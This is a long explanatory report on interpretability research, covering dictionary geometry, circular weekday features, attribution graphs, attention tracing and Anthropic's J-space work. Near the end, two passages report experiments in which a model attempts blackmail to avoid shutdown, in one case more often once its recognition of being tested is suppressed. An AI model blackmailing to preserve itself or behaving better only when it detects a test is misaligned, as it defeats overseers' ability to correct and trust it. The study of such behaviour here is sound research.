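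The directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary also have an arrangement. In the toy models of superposition, independent features spread out to reduce interference. But when Anthropic's researchers drew maps of their dictionaries with UMAP, related latents formed neighbourhoods. Splitting suggests one way this can happen. Suppose a general latent for San Francisco splits into two more specific ones, with directions s + td₁ and s + td₂. The shared part s and the details d₁ and d₂ all have length 1 and are at right angles. The cosine similarity of the two latents is then

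1 / (1 + t²)

which is 0.8 for t = 0.5 and 0.2 for t = 2. Nearby latents can therefore be variations on one concept, though the autoencoder may have created some of them, and the angle between them depends on how much detail each adds.

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for structure at three scales in dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. The smallest structures were "crystals", groups of four directions in which, for example, the step from "man" to "woman" is parallel to the step from "king" to "queen". Their first search of the dictionary found mostly noise. They then examined the model's own activations for pairs of words, such as countries and capitals, and found that irrelevant properties hid the pattern. One was word length ("Switzerland" is much longer than "Austria"), which was the largest difference between word pairs in the first layer. After they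 removed these properties with linear discriminant analysis, the pairs formed much clearer groups. But this method uses labels for which pairs belong to which relation to find directions that separate them, so some improvement was inevitable. The evidence for crystals is also stronger in the activations than in the dictionary.

At the middle scale, the researchers asked whether latents that are active in the same documents also have similar directions. They recorded which of 16,000 latents were active in each block of 256 tokens, across 50,000 documents. To measure how often two latents occur together they used several scores, of which the phi coefficient worked best:

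φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(n₁·n₀·n·₁n·₀)

Here n₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both latents are active, n₀₀ the number in which neither is, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ the numbers in which only one is. The four terms under the root are the numbers of blocks in which each latent is active and inactive. If two latents are each active in 20 of 100 blocks, and both are active in 15, then φ = 1,100/1,600 = 0.69.

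Grouping the latents by this score, without using their directions, produced two "lobes", one mostly for code and mathematics and one for English text. With three groups, the English lobe divided roughly into short messages and dialogue on one side and scientific papers on the other. The researchers also clustered the latents by direction, and these clusters agreed with the lobes 954 standard deviations more than they did when the cluster labels were shuffled. The real directions also predicted each latent's lobe better than random directions did, by 74 standard deviations. These controls show that the match between lobes and directions isn't due to chance. They don't measure how strong the match is, because with thousands of latents even a weak relation would be many standard deviations above chance. They also don't show that training the language model produced the lobes. Testing that would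 require a dictionary for a model with random weights.

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues measured how widely the whole cloud of directions spreads along each of its main axes. The variance falls roughly as a power of the axis's rank, with an exponent of −0.47 in layer 12 but about −0.25 in the first layer and layer 24. By this rule, the hundredth axis has about 11% of the variance of the first in layer 12, and about 32% in the other two layers. The researchers suggest that the middle layers may compress information into fewer dimensions. However, the decline is much steeper for the dictionary than for the activations it describes, so the autoencoder may produce part of it. Li and colleagues don't claim to know why any of these structures form.

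### Days and months on a circle

So far, this report has treated a feature as a single direction, which can only be more or less active. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some features need more than one dimension. They call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split it into two independent parts, or into a mixture of parts that don't occur together, at least one of which has fewer dimensions than the original feature. Otherwise, the feature is irreducible. Latitude and longitude could be independent parts, and dog breed could be a mixture with a direction for each breed. The days of the week, arranged as seven points on a circle, are irreducible because knowing one coordinate reveals a lot about the other, and no straight line passes through more than two of the points.

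To find such features, the researchers grouped a dictionary's latents by the similarity of their directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B. When the researchers ranked 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents by how irreducible they seemed, the three circles came 9th, 15th and 28th. Few of the other groups were easy to interpret, and the researchers didn't know whether more such features exist.

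They also tested whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions like "two days from Monday is", and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers replaced the position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this pushed the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They also tried positions throughout the plane, and Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

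Other quantities form curves that don't close. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026) cites work by Gurnee and others (2025) that found a smooth curve for the number of characters in a line of text. A curve is better than a single direction at giving neighbouring counts similar activations while keeping distant ones easy to tell apart.

### Why an autoencoder cuts a circle into pieces

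Suppose the seven days lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, at angles of 0, 51.4, 102.9 degrees and so on. A latent's activation can't be negative, so at least three directions are needed to reach every point. Each dictionary in this table can rebuild all seven days exactly:

| Directions in the dictionary | Latents active per day | Average L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3, spaced 120 degrees apart | 1.86 | 1.64 |
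| 4, pointing right, up, left and down | 1.86 | 1.27 |
| 7, one for each day | 1 | 1 |

If the autoencoder has enough latents, the sparsity penalty favours using seven, one for each day of the week. Their labels will be "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on, with no indication that the days form a circle. The latents' directions still lie on a circle, with a cosine similarity of 0.62 between neighbouring days and −0.90 between days three steps apart. A larger dictionary can divide a continuous curve into more pieces, which may have happened with Gorton's curve detectors.

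Goodfire gives a real example, a curve in a language model that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". It lists 23 latents that together reconstruct the curve. Their labels cover words beginning with "Port", the word "correlation" and descriptions of triangles, among other things, but none mentions rhyme.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, define a better outcome, in which a dictionary captures a manifold, meaning a curved shape with few dimensions. A dictionary does this if one small, fixed group of latents can rebuild every point on the manifold with little error. The alternative is tiling, in which different latents cover different parts, as with the seven days of the week. In artificial data with known shapes, capture was best when about four latents were active per input. With fewer,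 the dictionary split the shapes among unrelated latents. With many more, redundant latents became active at each point, which the researchers call dilution. Dictionaries for real language models showed a diluted mix of capture and tiling. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) also connects the shape of activations with how well dictionaries improve as they grow.

To recover the shapes afterwards, Bhalla and colleagues look for latents that tend to be active together or to exclude one another. A search for similar directions would not group the latents in the four-latent dictionary, because their directions have cosine similarities of 0 or −1. But "up" and "down" are never active together, and "up" is often active with "left" or "right". The method recovered every type of shape in the artificial data, but it is less reliable on real dictionaries, where one latent may help describe several shapes.

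The researchers think curved shapes explain several known failures of sparse autoencoders. Autoencoders trained with different seeds could split the same curve in different places, which would fit the studies of reproducible subspaces. Curves also make steering harder. If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, where no day lies. Goodfire tested steering in a small model that predicts images of a car in a valley. When the researchers moved the model's activations along the curve that represents the car's position, the car moved smoothly. When they moved the activations in a straight line, the image became garbled or the car jumped to another place.

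### A ring or seven spokes

Describing the days of the week as a circle suggests that the points between Monday and Tuesday also mean something. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very late on Monday" was slightly closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" was. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually from Wednesday to Thursday and found that the answer probabilities changed smoothly. But two separate directions could produce the same result, because the softmax turns a gradual shift in their strengths into a smooth change in probability.

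Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea more thoroughly on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL. When they moved Llama's layer 2 activations around the circle at a steady speed, the model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. The stable regions also extended inwards and outwards from the circle, like seven spokes. The effect was weaker but still present when they excluded the weekday names from the output, so part of it came from those names' scores. When they moved activations in layer 28, close to the end of the network, the output changed more smoothly, which may explain why earlier experiments found a continuous ring.

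Researchers also looked for anything that might lie between the weekdays on the circle. Adding a time of day moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. When the model had to predict an hour, moving the day along the circle had almost no effect, but moving it in a direction outside the circle that separates early from late times changed the prediction by one to two hours. Activations from tens of thousands of passages of ordinary text also fell into seven clusters.

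This is strong evidence against a continuous scale of time on the weekday circle. It is weaker evidence about shapes in general, because weekdays have only seven values with none in between, whereas a car's position or the number of characters in a line can take many. Gupta and colleagues recommend testing each proposed shape separately.

### Directions or shapes as the basic unit

Bhalla and colleagues want geometric objects to replace the directions that Olah and colleagues treated as basic in *Zoom In*. The two views are similar, since a direction is the simplest kind of shape. Any circle also lies in a plane defined by two directions, so later layers can still access it through ordinary weights. Engels and colleagues accept that the circles they describe are linear in this sense.

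The choice between directions and shapes matters when a researcher explains a calculation. Describing how a model adds one to seven days to a weekday takes 49 separate rules with seven weekday latents, but only one rule, a rotation, with the circle. The experiments on Mistral support the rotation for that task. One direction is enough to detect a mention of Tuesday, and Gupta and colleagues' spokes suggest that models do keep the days apart. Neither directions nor shapes are therefore the basic unit for every purpose. Directions are also much easier to find without labels, and few of the shapes found so far are as well tested as the weekday circle.

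A shape may also reveal more about the data than about the network. Goodfire's explanation for the circle of months is that neighbouring months appear in similar contexts. Suppose the similarity of two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, and falls smoothly with distance. The strongest patterns in the table of similarities, apart from a constant, are then two waves that rise and fall once a year. Plotting month m by these waves gives

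(cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12))

which is a circle. Any method that compresses such similarities could produce it, even one that never does arithmetic with months. GPT-2 has circles for both days and months, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months, roughly what guessing would achieve.

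## How features work together in language models

To explain how a model reaches an answer, researchers need more than a list of its features and their shapes. They also need to know which inputs activate each feature, which later features it feeds into, and whether changing it changes the answer.

### One feature for many forms of the same thing

An early example comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Gabriel Goh and colleagues described a neuron that responded to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man, to real spiders, and to pictures of the word "spider". These images look very different, so the neuron seemed to detect their shared subject rather than a particular shape or texture. CLIP's response to written words also made it easy to fool. When the researchers stuck a label reading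 "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

Language models have similarly abstract latents, even for pictures made entirely of text. In October 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku drawings of faces in ASCII art, which uses keyboard characters, and in SVG code. They removed any comments that named the parts. One latent was active on the eyes in both kinds of drawing and on prose about eyes in several languages.

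The eye latent depended on context. An @ sign activated it only after enough lines to suggest a head, and an SVG circle activated it only after a larger circle for the face. When the researchers moved the eyes to the top of the code, the latent stopped responding to them, because the model reads the code in order and nothing before the eyes suggested a face. In a similar test on a drawing of a dog, the researchers moved the mouth away from the eyes, and a latent for mouths was mistakenly most active on the dog's red collar.

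These latents can also affect what a model draws. Strengthening a latent that is normally active before the word "cat" made Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model add ears, whiskers and a muzzle to a face. The researchers found such latents in several Claude models, but tested them on only a handful of drawings, mostly of faces and animals.

Translations of the same text also activate many of the same latents, as Lindsey and colleagues found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Anthropic researchers returned to this result in September 2025 and noticed that the overlap between languages grew with the length of the text. This could have been an artefact, for instance if many of the shared latents only tracked position in the text. They therefore compared the first and last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs, since last sentences are no longer than first ones on average.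 The last sentences shared more latents than the first, whereas in unrelated paragraphs they shared fewer. Both results fit the explanation that the model represents a text's subject more fully as it processes more of the text, but they don't show that the model uses the shared latents to produce its answers.

### Replacing the MLP layers

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model but not how the next MLP layer transforms them. A transcoder is a similar network that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so its latents can stand in for the layer's neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version called a cross-layer transcoder. The latents of layer ℓ have the activations

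aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

where xˡ is the residual stream at that layer. The predicted output of the MLP in layer ℓ is

ŷˡ = Σ W_decᵏ→ˡ aᵏ, summed over all layers k up to ℓ

In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent in layer 3 can contribute directly to the MLP outputs of layer 3 and every later layer. Like a crosscoder, the transcoder needs only one latent for a feature that matters in many layers, so the circuits are shorter. Training reduces the squared error of the predicted MLP outputs and a sparsity penalty, both summed over all layers. The largest transcoders had 10 million latents for a small 18-layer model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

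When the largest transcoder replaced all the MLP layers in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had chosen prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. Still, the replacement matches the original model too rarely to explain it, and this is partly because errors build up from layer to layer.

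To study one prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement by adding back the transcoder's error at every layer and keeping the original attention patterns, which determine how much information moves to each token from each earlier one. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, but it could still reach that output in a different way.

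The researchers then build an attribution graph:

1. Record which latents are active on the prompt, typically around a hundred per token.
2. Make a node for each active latent, each input token, each error and each likely output token.
3. Calculate how much each node adds to each later one. If latent s has activation a_s, its contribution to latent t is A = a_s w, where w is the total weight of the direct paths from s to t.
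4. Remove the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes while reducing the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by only 20%.
5. Label the remaining latents and group similar ones.
6. Change some of the latents in the original model and check whether the others, and the output, change as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

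Lindsey and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, while the word "capital" activates latents that make the names of capitals more likely. Both groups then activate latents that make "Austin" more likely. The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model both identifies the state and uses a memorised link between the two cities.

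As an invented example, suppose the "say Austin" latent in such a graph receives 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 from Texas, 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 from "say a capital" and 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 directly from Dallas, for a total of 4.2. The graph predicts that switching off the Texas latent would reduce the total to 2.2. If the real model's answer didn't change, the path through Texas would be a poor explanation.

In the real experiment, suppressing the Texas latents made "Austin" less likely. When the researchers replaced them with latents for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The replacement changed only the state, and the model gave the new state's capital, which is good evidence for the step through Texas, though only for one kind of question in one model. Ameisen and colleagues report that such interventions generally have effects in the direction the graphs predict, with some deviations.

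### A test on a known circuit

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tried the method in GPT-2 Small, on a task for which Hanna, Liu and Variengien had traced a circuit of neurons in 2023. The prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and the model had to continue with a later year. Goodfire's transcoder had 589,824 latents and reproduced 59% of the model's tokens. This figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 50% because the test texts differed.

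The graph contained latents that were active before large numbers, and one that was active before a date in Roman numerals. But when the starting year changed, these latents behaved differently from the known neurons, which favour years after the one in the prompt. The graph's most influential latent for the answer "18" favoured years after about 12 regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 even after a prompt about 1790. Another latent contributed only for starting years from 6 to 14.

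The most likely explanation is that one prompt shows only part of how the model does the task. The model may have many latents for different ranges of years, and the graph for 1711 includes only those that were useful for that prompt. The graph does not show the model's general method of comparing numbers.

Other groups can now run such tests more easily. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making attribution graphs of open models. Researchers from five organisations have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features.

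### Adding attention to the graph

The most serious omission in these graphs is how attention patterns form. Ameisen and colleagues prompted the 18-layer model with "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph has clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but almost none from "National". The researchers suspect that "National" mainly affects where the model attends, which the method doesn't capture because it holds attention patterns fixed.

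A July 2025 note by Olah for Anthropic describes two parts of each attention head in terms of features. One matrix determines what information the head moves, and another determines which token the information comes from. The first graphs included only the effects of the former. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the latter. Before the softmax, a head's score for taking information from token k to token q is

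score = x_qᵀ W x_k

where x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the two tokens and W is the head's matrix for choosing tokens. If a sparse autoencoder describes each stream as a sum of latents, the score becomes

score ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ)

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the latents' activations at q and k, and vᵢ and vⱼ are their directions. Each term measures how much one pair of latents increases or decreases the head's attention to token k.

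One test used a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The first graph showed only an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the answer. With the new method, the researchers found that the relevant heads attended more to tokens with a latent for the name of an aunt or uncle. When they weakened this latent only in the attention calculation of 3–10% of the heads, the model suggested other typical aunts' names. They got the same effect with fewer than half as many heads when they kept the other heads' attention fixed, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

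In another case, the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Attention heads favoured the option on which a "correct answer" latent was active. Weakening this latent on the right option and adding it to a wrong one switched the model's answer to the wrong option.

This work explains steps that the first graphs left out, but it replaces transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream. As a result, the connections through MLP layers are no longer linear and may apply only to the prompt under study. The method also has no automatic way to find out why a head attends less to some tokens than to others.

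### Downstream connections and steering

A latent's connections can also help predict what will happen when researchers change it. In May 2026, Anthropic described two latents that were both active on the word "green" and made words for green more likely. When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing latent A had no effect, but suppressing latent B led the model to answer "Red".

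Latents A and B differed in the later latents they fed. The researchers ranked these connections by weight, adjusted for how the latents are active together on ordinary text. A fed latents for the hexadecimal codes that represent colours in software, while B fed latents for naming colours. This suggested that A should matter when a prompt asks for a colour's hex code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and suppressed A, the model gave the code for blue.

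They then collected ten groups of three to five similar latents. In each group, only one latent changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group from most to least likely to have changed the answer. The score is (rank of the correct latent − 1)/(number of latents − 1), so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5.

| What Opus received about each latent | Average score |
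|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and the output tokens it favours | 0.446 |
| Examples and downstream latents | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With five candidates, the best score corresponds to an average rank of 2.4, compared with 2.8 for examples alone and 3 for guessing, so downstream connections help modestly. The test used only ten groups, and Anthropic describes the work as preliminary.

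The researchers applied the same idea to a test in which an AI assistant can avoid shutdown by blackmailing somebody. Only one of several latents for desperation had connections suggesting that it was involved in acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Strengthening that latent made Claude Haiku 4.5 attempt blackmail, while strengthening the others did not.

### The J-space

An attribution graph describes one prompt in detail. Two months later, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked instead for directions that have a similar effect on a model's words in many contexts. They calculated

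J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and h_final is the stream at the last layer. The derivative is a table, called a Jacobian, of how much each coordinate of the final stream would change if a coordinate at layer ℓ changed slightly. The average covers 1,000 prompts and includes effects on later tokens as well as the current one.

In its last step, the model uses a matrix W_U to turn the final stream into token scores. Each row of W_U J_ℓ, called a J-lens vector, is therefore a direction at layer ℓ that on average makes one token more likely, either now or later. An older method, the logit lens, applies W_U to earlier layers without correcting for changes between those layers and the final one, so its results are less reliable at earlier layers.

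For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens vector for "spider" is strongly active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-space is the set of activations that can be made by adding together a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive strengths. These vectors resemble the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, but each has a label from the start and there is no dictionary to train. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance of the model's activations, and it has no single direction for an idea such as "prompt injection", which takes more than one token.

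### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers exchange two of them. If V contains the vectors for "spider" and "ant", and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, then c = V⁺h gives the strengths of the two vectors in the activation h. The new activation is

h' = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ swaps the two strengths. Everything else in h stays the same. After this swap, Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

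Similar swaps on 50 questions with an unstated middle step produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This extends the reasoning traced from Dallas to Austin to more questions and models, though all three models come from one company. Swapping the middle step worked best at layers about 17% earlier than swapping the answer did, so the two seem to be separate stages. This makes it less likely that the swaps worked simply because the vector for "spider" contained some of the vector for "8".

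Results from this method also support the idea that languages share features. When the researchers asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "small" and replaced the English vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", it answered with the Chinese word for "long".

The researchers next asked whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They found a direction for each concept without the J-lens, by averaging activations on prompts about that concept and subtracting a baseline. They split this direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in the first experiment below and roughly 10–15% in the second.

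| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five when naming a chosen item | New answer to a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's direction | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |

When the researchers also stopped the remainder from affecting the J-space in later layers, the remainder's success rate fell to 0% and 6%. Part of this large contrast follows from the definition of J-lens vectors. The researchers chose these vectors for their effect on the model's words, so other directions were always likely to affect its answers less.

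Claude seems to use one representation of a passage's language to answer questions about it and another to write in it. Researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and other languages, then replaced a representation of the passage's language inside the model with that of another language, such as French. After this swap, Claude said a Spanish passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so the swap did not disrupt everything it wrote. The experiment covered eight passages.

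Removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token gave a similar result on a wider range of tasks. The most severe version of this removal reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected its performance on multiple-choice knowledge tests or judgements of sentiment. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, probably because it could store intermediate results in the text.

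The researchers also removed vectors for words such as "fake" and "scenario" while Sonnet 4.5 took a blackmail test. The model then wrote that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on recognising the test, though it still refused in most runs.

### The comparison with a global workspace

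According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work separately, and information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space has a similar function. The model can report the J-space's contents, change them when instructed, and use them for different tasks.

The evidence for this last property is mixed. In one experiment, researchers swapped France for China in questions about a country's capital, language and continent, and made similar swaps for months, animals and numbers. The intended answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Most failures occurred when the original concept's vector was already weak, so the model may represent those concepts in a form that single-token vectors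 don't capture.

The structural evidence comes from the model's internals rather than its answers. In the middle layers, the next MLP layer amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as it amplifies random directions. The J-space also has a limited capacity. When Claude read long lists of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at a time.

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that a transformer has the full structure that the theory attributes to the brain. They found no clearly separate specialised modules, and information passes through the layers once for each token, without the loops that sustain activity in a brain. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

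Two of the neuroscientists who developed global workspace theory commented at Anthropic's invitation. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) call the finding a landmark but list several differences between the J-space and the brain's workspace. For example, the J-space has no dedicated units, whereas they expect the brain's workspace to have specialised neurons.

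Gurnee and colleagues also looked for evidence of ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace, by testing mixtures of two country names. In early layers the activation changed gradually with the mixture, but from about 38% of the way through the model it switched sharply from one country to the other. This fits the theory, but sharp switches may be common in language models. Gupta and colleagues, who did not refer to a workspace, found similar switches between days of the week.

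### Replications and doubts

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, offer a simpler account of what the J-lens finds. They show that it favours coherent features, whose effects grow as they pass through the model and remain consistent across contexts. Consistency matters because the J-lens averages effects over contexts. If a direction raises a token's score by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero and the J-lens misses it, however important it is, whereas a direction that always raises the score by 0.6 keeps its full effect in the average. Ostrow and colleagues say that this preference explains earlier results with the J-lens, but they take no position on whether such features form a workspace.

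*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* also separates the method from the theory. It concludes that the J-space captures something significant whether or not it resembles a workspace, but warns that it is easy to read too much into explanations made after seeing the results.

Evidence from outside Anthropic is growing. Neel Nanda's invited commentary includes a replication of some findings on an open model, and Ferreira da Silva reports that many of the key results hold in Qwen3.6-27B. A programmer has also reimplemented the method for smaller Qwen and Gemma models in *JLence*. But an attempt on GPT-2 failed. The J-lens predicted the model's output worse than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, even after the experimenter increased the sample from 30 to 150 sequences. Anthropic used 1,000 prompts and a much larger model. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how large a model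 must be to develop a J-space like Claude's.
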